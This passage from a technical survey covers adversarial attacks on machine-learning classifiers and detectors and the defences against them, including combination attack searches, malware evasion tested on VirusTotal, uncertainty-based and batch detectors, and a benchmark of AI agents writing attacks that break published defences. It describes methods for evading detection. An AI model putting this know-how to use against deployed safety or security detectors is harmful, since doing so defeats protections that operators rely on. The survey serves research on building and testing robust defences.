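A and B are the strongest attacks individually, but together they cover only seven of the ten inputs. C and D are weaker individually but together cover all ten. Pairing a strong attack with a weak one covers eight. A search that scores whole combinations would find C and D, while picking the top two attacks from a ranking would miss them.

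*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) applies this idea to text classifiers. Its attacks replace a few words to change the classifier's label, and the attacker sees only the label. OASIS picks an ordered chain of three attacks from a pool of seven. Each attack starts from the original text, and the chain stops at the first success. It is therefore closer to a worst-case attack, such as MEAD's, than to a sequential attack.

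The search aims for a high success rate and a small share of changed words. It uses NSGA-II to find chains that offer good trade-offs between the two, then picks the chain closest to an ideal point that combines the best value of each. Chen and colleagues ran the search once, on 100 film reviews and a BERT classifier, and reused the winning chain on five other models and four other datasets. Each attack could make at most 1,000 queries and change at most 10% of the words.

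The chain beat the best single attack in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.3 to 15.8 percentage points, with a median of about 3. On a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model, it also beat a chain of the three strongest single attacks, with success rates of 42.0% versus 40.1% on the SST-2 dataset and 56.5% versus 49.5% on Yahoo. The 49.5% figure is odd because that chain starts with HQAAttack, which succeeds on 55.8% of the Yahoo texts by itself. A chain should do at least as well as its first attack, which has the full query allowance.

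The order of the attacks matters because they share the same query allowance. A chain that ran HQAAttack second, after an attack called VIWHard, succeeded on only 27.3% of the Yahoo texts, presumably because VIWHard had used up most of the queries. The genetic search was probably unnecessary. Seven attacks form only 210 ordered chains of three, and the search could score more than that over ten generations of 30 chains, so testing every chain should have taken about the same amount of computation.

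### Putting a detector into the search

None of these four image and text methods had a detector in the loop. Adding one to a genetic search would be simple, because the algorithm needs only a score for each sequence and no gradient from the detector. In the objective of Mao and colleagues, an image would count as a success only if the classifier mislabels it and its uncertainty is below the threshold:

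$$-\sum_x \big[F(s(x))\neq y \;\text{ and }\; U(s(x))\le\tau\big] + \alpha\sum_i t_i$$

This could change which combination is best. Suppose a detector flags every input that attack D alters and none that A, B or C alter. C and D together then succeed on only five inputs, while A and B together succeed on seven. A search that ignored the detector would have chosen C and D.

The pool would also need operations that lower the uncertainty directly, as the second stage of PGD+ does. Most attacks in the existing pools are designed to change the label, so a search over them could lower the uncertainty only as a side effect. In its current form, OASIS would probably do badly against an uncertainty-based detector, because it accepts the first text that the classifier mislabels and favors small changes. Such a text is likely to lie close to the class boundary, where uncertainty is high.

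If the detector uses random draws, a search that picks the best of thousands of noisy results will favour combinations that scored well by chance, so the final test would need new images and new draws.

### Mixtures of attacks on malware classifiers

In malware research, a "detector" is a classifier that labels programs harmless or malicious. The attack targets this classifier, not a separate test for adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) attacked Android malware detectors of this kind.

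The attacker's main constraint is that the altered app must still do its harm. Permitted changes include requesting extra permissions, inserting unused code, renaming components, encrypting text and disguising calls to the operating system. Li and Li let the attacker combine several generation methods with several sets of permitted changes, in two ways:

- The "max" strategy tries every pairing on an app and keeps the version with the highest classification loss.
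- The iterative "max" strategy repeats this for up to five rounds, each starting from the previous winner.

Mao and colleagues fix one sequence for all inputs, but the iterative strategy chooses again for each app in every round. It is also greedy, always taking the best next step even when a worse one might lead to a better result later.

The evaluation covered 26 attacks. Ten used gradients, four were gradient-free, five disguised the code with standard obfuscation tools, four transferred from other classifiers, and three were mixtures. The six target classifiers included two ensembles of neural networks trained on mixed attacks, one of them with extra measures to make its members differ.

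On the Drebin dataset, the two ensembles were 76% and 71% accurate on malware under the strongest single attack, and 36% and 51% accurate under the strongest mixture. On the newer Androzoo dataset, the mixture lowered each ensemble's accuracy by about 10 points more than the single attack did. Ensembles were not consistently safer than one network trained on the same mixed attacks. Under the strongest mixture, the single network was more accurate than both ensembles on Drebin (63%) but less accurate than both on Androzoo (19%). Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its members are already robust.

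Li and Li also sent 800 altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners. Most of the altered apps triggered fewer than 25 scanners, while nearly all the originals had triggered at least 24. The changes barely affected some scanners, such as Kaspersky's. It is less clear how many of the altered apps still worked. Li and Li checked ten in an emulator. Two failed to run even in their original form, and only three of the other eight ran after the changes. The success rates therefore probably overstate the danger, since an app that won't start is no threat even if it evades the scanners.

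These attacks had no uncertainty score in the loop either.

### How uncertainty scores fared under a mixed attack

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, measured uncertainty under the same type of attack. They built six versions of each of four Android malware classifiers, 24 in all. One version was unmodified, and another used temperature scaling, which adjusts the classifier's confidence after training. The other four were a Monte Carlo dropout version, a variational Bayesian version and two kinds of ensemble. The dropout and Bayesian versions made ten random passes per app.

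The attacker had no access to these classifiers and created 1,100 altered apps by attacking a substitute. The mixture combined several forms of PGD with GDKDE, a method that moves an app towards a region where harmless apps are common. For comparison, a mimicry attack made malicious apps resemble particular harmless apps. Neither attack used the uncertainty score. The table gives the share of malicious apps that the classifiers recognised, with the range over the six versions.

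| Classifier | What it examines | No attack | Mixed attack | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Presence of listed features | 96.0% to 96.6% | 0% | 64.6% to 69.9% |
| MultimodalNN | Counts of five kinds of feature | 96.8% to 97.8% | 0% | 84.3% to 89.6% |
| DeepDroid | Sequence of program instructions | 87.3% to 95.0% | 84.0% to 93.6% | 82.0% to 92.8% |
| Droidetec | Sequence of function calls | 98.1% to 99.2% | 66.0% to 80.9% | 88.8% to 96.2% |

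The mixed attack succeeded on every app against the first two classifiers, whichever method estimated the uncertainty. The classifiers were also extremely confident in their wrong predictions. Li and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the right answer, which is 1 for a malicious app. The score on malicious apps reaches 1 only when the classifier gives every one of them a zero probability of being malicious. It was 1.000 for every version of the two classifiers except those with temperature scaling.

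With that score, the average probability of "malicious" can be at most about 0.05%, so the predictive entropy is close to zero for nearly every app. Variance and mutual information must then be close to zero too, so a detector that flags high uncertainty would miss these apps. Temperature scaling softened the predictions only slightly, to an average probability of at most 1.5%.

This is strong evidence that a mixed attack that targets only the label can also defeat an uncertainty score, even when it is crafted on a substitute model. But the conditions favoured the attacker. With only two classes, the probability can't spread over several wrong labels, and the changes to an app can be large. Against an undefended classifier, the strongest mixture in the earlier study by Li and Li changed an average of 2,600 of an app's 10,000 features. It is also unclear how much the mixing contributed, because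 Li, Qiu and colleagues did not test PGD and GDKDE separately.

DeepDroid's better result probably has little to do with uncertainty. DeepDroid uses program instructions, which the substitute did not use and the attack changed only incidentally. Its unmodified version also kept 85.5% accuracy, and two of the versions with uncertainty estimates reached about 93%. An attack designed for DeepDroid might have been much more effective.

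### AI agents that write the attack

A search can only combine the attacks in its pool, but an AI agent can write new attack code for a particular defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this ability. The agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them falls below half its normal level.

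The benchmark includes 51 implementations of published defences, taken from 46 papers, and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. The papers cover detectors such as MagNet, feature squeezing and the honeypot defence, as well as randomised defences such as stochastic activation pruning and Barrage of Random Transforms. They do not cover the dropout detector or the minimum-uncertainty detector.

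Carlini and colleagues split the job into four tasks, much as a human attacker would. The table shows for how many of the 51 published implementations the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed each task.

| Task | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with one FGSM step | 13 |
| Extend this to an iterative attack | 11 |

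The 11 successes amount to about 21%. The same agent broke 13 of the 24 exercises, while one based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Tidy code made the task much easier. At the first stage, an agent sometimes rejected its own correct version of a randomised defence because different random draws kept the outputs from exactly matching the original's. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

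These scores date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the scores don't show what current agents can do. The benchmark is also of limited use for studying detectors because it measures accuracy, which doesn't show how many of the altered images a detector would have flagged. Agents reduced MagNet's accuracy from 71.1% to 0.1%, for example, but some of the images they altered might have been flagged. To test agents against an uncertainty-based detector, the benchmark would have to count only the images that are misclassified and also pass the detector.

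## Defences built to face several attacks

Defenders have responded to combination attacks in four main ways. They combine several detectors, train a network to be more uncertain about altered inputs, train a detector on attacks designed to evade it, or test inputs in batches.

### Weak detectors joined together

Combining detectors might help against varied attacks, because one detector may catch an adversarial image that another misses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Adversarial Example Defenses* against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. They attacked feature squeezing, an ensemble of specialist classifiers, and their own combination of three unrelated detectors.

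Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels, and on a copy smoothed with a median filter. Its score is the largest difference between any two of the three predictions. The two kinds of squeezing should complement each other, because reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few.

He et al. first attacked each kind of squeezing separately, on a random sample of 100 test images per dataset. The table gives the average $L_2$ distance their attack needed to fool the classifier.

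| Squeezing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (to 1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing (3 × 3 filter on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |

The attack succeeded on every image in these tests. Rounding gives no usable gradient, so He and colleagues checked after each step whether the rounded copy also fooled the classifier, and restarted from several random points. Smoothing did not make the attack any harder. The full detector, with both kinds of squeezing, was not much stronger than rounding alone. The attack evaded all three unrelated detectors at once with only slightly more distortion than it needed for the strongest one. He and colleagues suggest that combining defences fails because adversarial examples made for one defence often work against others.

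Combining detectors increases false alarms. If three detectors each flag 5% of clean images independently, a system that rejects any image flagged by at least one of them will reject about 14% of clean images. To bring the total back to 5%, each detector can flag only about 1.7%, which requires a higher threshold and makes the detector easier to evade.

### A mixture chosen for the worst case

*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* offers a more careful way to join detectors. It is a response to MEAD, in which a detector must catch every successful version of an image. Detector k gives a pair of probabilities, $q_k$, that the image is clean or adversarial. The method looks for a combined pair q that solves

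$$\min_{q}\,\max_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{q_k}\big[-\log q\big]$$

The combined verdict $q$ should be as good as possible even if the detector that disagrees with it most is right. The paper replaces this objective with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. Apart from a constant, the bound is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence from any detector's verdict $q_k$ to $q$. The $q$ that minimises this bound is a weighted average of the detectors' verdicts, and the method computes new weights for every image.

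Suppose four detectors give an image probabilities of 0.99, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 of being adversarial. Their plain average is 0.42, but the minimax answer is 0.575. With only two possible verdicts, the minimax answer depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities, so one high probability can outweigh several low ones. One low probability can also pull the answer down. If three detectors give 0.99 and one gives 0.10, the answer is still 0.575, although the average is 0.77.

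The experiments use four small networks that take only the classifier's raw outputs as input. Each was trained on PGD images made with one of MEAD's four losses. The table compares the mixture on CIFAR-10 with NSS, the detector with the best overall score in MEAD.

| Attacks | AUC, NSS | AUC, minimax mixture |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_1$ budget 40 | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| C&W, $L_2$ | 56.4 | 53.4 |
| PGD, BIM and FGSM, $L_\infty$ budget 0.03125 | 83.0 | 82.3 |
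| The same three with Square Attack, budget 0.125 | 9.4 | 88.9 |
| The same three with C&W, budget 0.3125 | 63.2 | 80.0 |
| Rotation and shift | 88.5 | 82.7 |

Averaged over MEAD's four groups of attacks, the mixture scores about 81.0 and NSS 71.8. Part of that lead comes from one group on which NSS scores a doubtful 9.4. NSS has exactly the same score against Square Attack alone, which suggests that the group score covers only the images on which Square Attack succeeded. Without that group, the lead shrinks to about six points.

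The mixture also had an advantage because its detectors were trained on all four of the losses used in the test. Against a version of AutoAttack adapted to MEAD, its AUC at $L_\infty$ budgets was only 76 to 79, and it had to flag about 60% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacked ones. Adding feature squeezing, a different kind of detector, as a fifth member helped more, raising the AUC against C&W from 53.4 to 86.4. Designers could add an uncertainty-based detector in the same way if they converted its score to a probability.

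The paper also reports attacks on the classifier and all four detectors together. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25 and a weight of 0.1 on the detectors in the attack's objective, the AUC fell from 95.9 to 36.5, and the mixture had to flag 96.4% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacked ones. A weight of 10 left the AUC at 65.4, perhaps because the attack used too much of its allowed perturbation to fool the detectors. The researchers tried no weight between 0 and 0.1, so a better-tuned attack might weaken the defence further.

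An attacker doesn't have to fool all the detectors in one optimisation, although the paper argues that needing access to every detector makes the mixture harder to fool. At a budget of 0.03125, attacks on one detector at a time lowered the AUC from 82.3 to 45.3, most of the way to the 40.2 reached by attacking all four together.

### Several uncertainty tests in one detector

*Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) presents a detector, SFAD, that combines several tests of uncertainty. Three small networks each take as input the output of one of the classifier's last three layers, after processing such as compression or added noise. A fourth network takes the three networks' class probabilities as input.

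All four are versions of SelectiveNet, a network that gives a label and a separate score for whether it should answer at all. SelectiveNet learns to make few errors on the images it accepts. To stop it from accepting almost nothing, the training loss includes the penalty

$$\lambda\,\max(0,\,c-\phi)^2$$

where φ is the share of images it accepts, c is the target share and λ sets the penalty's strength. SFAD then looks for low selection scores, low class probabilities, and disagreement between the fourth network's label and the original classifier's. It learns from clean images only, and its thresholds reject 10% of them.

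Against attackers with full access to the classifier, SFAD detected at least 89.8% of adversarial images for every attack except PGD, where detection fell to about 65% on average. Attacks designed to produce high-confidence errors failed completely on MNIST, but SFAD was only 58% robust to them on CIFAR-10. PGD and the high-confidence attacks both tend to push images far past the class boundary, which would explain SFAD's weaker results against them.

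Aldahdooh and colleagues argue that SFAD should be harder to evade because an attacker has to fool every part of it, but the results of He and colleagues give reason to doubt this. The SFAD paper defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the classifier, but not necessarily the detector. An attacker who put all of SFAD's signals into one objective could well push detection below 65%.

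### Teaching a network to be uncertain about noise

Monte Carlo dropout relies on whatever uncertainty the trained network has. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a Bayesian network to give high uncertainty on altered images, without making any adversarial examples.

LiBRe starts with a trained classifier and makes only its last few layers Bayesian, such as the final block of a ResNet-50. It keeps several copies of those layers, all starting with the same weights, and one copy of everything before them. During further training, each image goes to a randomly chosen copy, so the copies learn from different images and gradually diverge. This takes far less computation than training several complete networks.

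The detector measures how much the hidden features z vary between T random draws from the copies:

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|z_t-\bar z\big\|^2$$

Features exist in any network, so the same score also works for face recognition and object detection. To raise it on altered images, Deng and colleagues add uniform random noise to training images and reward the copies for disagreeing about them. The reward for each noisy image is

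$$\min\big(\|z_1-z_2\|^2,\;\gamma\big)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the features from two different copies. If these are (1, 2) and (3, 2), the squared distance is 4 and the uncertainty score is 2. The limit γ stops the reward from growing once the copies are far enough apart.

LiBRe measures how much the hidden features vary. High confidence in a wrong label limits how much the class probabilities can vary, but not the hidden features. An attack on the label alone may therefore lower LiBRe's score less than it lowers a dropout detector's.

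An attacker with a copy of LiBRe can also compute the exact gradient of the variance without EOT, because there are few enough copies of the last layers to run them all. The attacker also avoids the problem Carlini and Wagner had when they put the variance into their objective in 2017, because features don't flatten out near 0 and 1 as probabilities do. LiBRe is therefore a good target for orthogonal gradient descent.

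Deng and colleagues chose random noise because the possible noisy images include every adversarial image within the same budget. But a random sample will almost never contain one. In a linear model of a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 weights of equal size w, FGSM with budget ε changes the output by 3,072εw, while uniform noise within the same budget typically changes it by about 32εw, or 1% as much. What the network learns from noise might therefore not carry over to attacks, but it did to some extent in Deng and colleagues' tests, where the noise term greatly improved detection.

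The training may also cause more false alarms, because a network trained to be uncertain about noise may flag photographs that are merely grainy.

### Training the detector on attacks aimed at it

Adversarial training usually makes the classifier more robust, often at some cost to its accuracy on clean images. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, left the classifier unchanged and trained only the detector. Their method, RADAR, solves

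$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(g_\phi(x+\delta),\text{adv}\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the classifier and g is the detector, with weights φ. The first loss is high when the classifier gives a wrong label, and the second is high when the detector fails to flag the image. The attack chooses the change δ that maximises the sum. Training then adjusts φ to better detect such images, and the next round of attacks targets the updated detector.

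The classification loss and the detector's loss can push an image in different directions, so Lapid and colleagues use the selective and orthogonal attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues instead of just adding the losses together. The selective attack drops the classification loss once the label is wrong and the detector's loss once the image passes the detector.

Their printed formula for the orthogonal version contains the same swap as the original paper's. As written, it subtracts a vector parallel to the gradient being followed, so the result lies along that gradient and isn't perpendicular to the other one. If the code followed the formula exactly, it would have lost the benefit of the projection, and the detector would have been trained and tested against a weaker attack. The accompanying text, however, describes the correct method.

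Lapid and colleagues tested RADAR with six detector architectures on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They report that RADAR made the detectors significantly better at catching adaptive attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy. RADAR never updates the classifier, so the classifier's own accuracy could not have changed, and the drawback that matters for a detector is a higher rate of false alarms.

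The minimax paper includes a small experiment of the same kind, with less encouraging results. The researchers retrained their four detectors on adaptive PGD attacks and tested them at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25. Individually, the retrained detectors had AUCs of 26 to 36. The mixture's AUC rose from 36.5 to 54.6, but it still had to flag 73% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacked ones. The networks were very small and were scored under MEAD's strict count, so the result does not contradict RADAR, but it does show that training on adaptive attacks does not guarantee protection against them.

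RADAR's main strength is that it trains against the kind of attack that broke earlier detectors. Its robustness still depends on how well the training attack searches for adversarial examples. A detector that withstands one optimiser may fail against a better one, as the randomised classifier of Sitawarin and colleagues did. A detector that uses random draws would also need EOT at every training step, which multiplies the computation.

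### Testing images in batches

USAD, the batch detector of Zhou and colleagues, improves on an earlier detector, SAMMD, which compares the average features of a batch with those of a reference set of clean images. The average can stay the same when the spread changes. If clean images have feature values of −1 and 1 and adversarial ones have −3 and 3, both averages are zero. SAMMD transforms the features before averaging them, so it can in principle detect this difference, but it needs more images to do so.

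USAD measures the spread directly. For a set Z of images, it computes

$$\hat V(Z)=1-\text{average similarity between pairs of images in } Z$$

where the similarity of two images falls from 1 towards 0 as their features move apart. The test statistic is the squared difference between the values for the batch and the reference set. The second statistic, the features' response to noise, uses 200 noisy copies of each image. USAD then combines the two statistics, giving less weight to information that they share.

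The table gives the share of batches that each test flagged when all 50 images in the batch were adversarial. Each test also raised false alarms on about 5% of clean batches. The classifiers were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Attack | SAMMD, budget 1/255 | USAD, budget 1/255 | SAMMD, budget 2/255 | USAD, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AutoAttack | 10.7% | 74.8% | 31.0% | 99.8% |
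| ImageNet | BIM | 10.2% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet | C&W | 5.5% | 64.0% | 9.4% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 16.0% | 29.8% | 55.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 14.8% | 21.9% | 25.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 14.7% | 52.8% | 13.9% | 85.0% |

USAD did better in every row. At the smallest budget, the largest improvement was against AutoAttack on ImageNet, from 10.7% to 74.8%, while the gains against BIM were modest. Once the budget reached 2/255, USAD detected most batches in all six rows.

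### Attackers who know the batch test

Zhou and colleagues also evaluated attackers who knew the test. The table gives the results of their joint-objective PGD attack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255.

| Test | Batch of 10, ordinary PGD | Batch of 10, adaptive PGD | Batch of 50, ordinary PGD | Batch of 50, adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise only | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
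| USAD (both) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The spread statistic did better than the other statistic against ordinary PGD but worse against an attacker who knew about it. Using both clearly helped, but the attack was weak, since Zhou and colleagues set all their iterative attacks to five steps. The formula for this attack also gives the statistic a fixed weight of 1, which has the same drawback as in any joint-objective attack.

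A longer attack did much better against USAD, which detected only 44.8% of batches of 50 when Zhou and colleagues ran an adaptive version of C&W for 200 steps on CIFAR-10. A recent detector that judges images one by one caught none of the images from its own version of the attack. The average $L_2$ change was 0.072, or about a third of a brightness step per colour value if spread evenly over the image. Changes that small are hard to detect anyway, which may partly explain the lower detection rate. The attacker had also used very little of a normal perturbation budget and could have changed the images more to evade detection.

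### What a batch test cannot say about one image

When USAD flags a batch of 50 images, it doesn't identify which ones are adversarial. All 50 might be, or only 10, or none if it's a false alarm. The operator can reject the whole batch, slow down the sender or pass the images to another detector. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the images by their contribution to the result, but the limit on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole. The test also can't run until the batch is full, and a single adversarial image can do its harm before then.

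An attacker can exploit this by hiding a few adversarial images among many clean ones. The table gives USAD's detection rates on CIFAR-10 for PGD with a budget of 8/255, a large budget for this detector.

| Adversarial share of the batch | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

When 2% of images are adversarial, a batch of 50 contains one, and USAD flags that batch no more often than a clean one. Larger batches help only to a limited extent because the reference set had only 100 images. With n reference images and m in the batch, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m), which rises only from 33 to 91 as the batch grows from 50 images to 1,000. If the adversarial share halves, detection requires about four times the effective sample size, so the defender needs a larger reference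 set as well as a larger batch.

The test can also react to harmless changes. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new, unaltered photographs of the same ten classes. The spread statistic flagged 9.8% of batches from it and the noise statistic 7.8%, instead of the intended 5%. Detection of ordinary PGD at 4/255 stayed above 99% even when the thresholds were raised to allow only 1% false alarms on these photographs. To set the thresholds this way, an operator would need examples of the harmless changes in advance.

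### What a strong detector would imply

Zhou and colleagues defend batch testing partly by citing Florian Tramèr's 2022 paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them*. The paper's central argument is a reduction that turns a robust detector into a robust classifier.

Suppose a classifier and detector are robust together at a budget ε. The classifier labels a clean image x correctly and the detector passes it. For every altered image within ε of x, either the label is still correct or the detector flags the image. Someone could then build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2:

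1. Take the image to classify, x′, which may be adversarial.
2. Search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector passes.
3. Report the original classifier's label for that image.

If x′ is within ε/2 of x, the search succeeds, because x is within range and the detector passes it. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 from x′ and therefore at most ε from x. Since the detector passes it, its label must be correct. A detector robust at 8/255 thus implies a classifier robust at 4/255.

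The construction also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector. The detector flags x′ unless the classifier gives every image within ε/2 of x′ the same label. If x′ is within ε of x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels that point correctly. If x′ passes, it has the same label as that point, so its label is also correct.

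The reduction makes very strong detection claims suspect. Suppose a paper reports that at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, its classifier mislabels 5% of clean images, its detector flags another 5%, and no attack succeeds on more than 10% of images. If these figures held against every possible attack, a classifier with at least 80% accuracy at 8/255 would exist. In the 2022 tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, adversarially trained classifiers kept 45% to 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The detection claim would therefore imply a major advance in robust classification. Weak attacks are often a likelier explanation, and they explained the results of the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues broke.

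However, the reduction doesn't refute such a claim, because nobody could run the classifier it produces. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image could take only three values, the search would cover about $10^{1466}$ images. Good detectors could therefore exist while equally robust classifiers exist only in this impractical form. The reduction also halves the budget, so a detector at 8/255 should be compared with a classifier at 4/255, where robustness is easier to achieve.

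The argument also applies only to claims about every image within the budget. A detection rate against a fixed list of attacks, such as MEAD's, doesn't cover every such image, so it implies nothing about robust classifiers. The reduction doesn't apply directly to USAD either, because the search requires a decision on each image and USAD's batch test doesn't give one.
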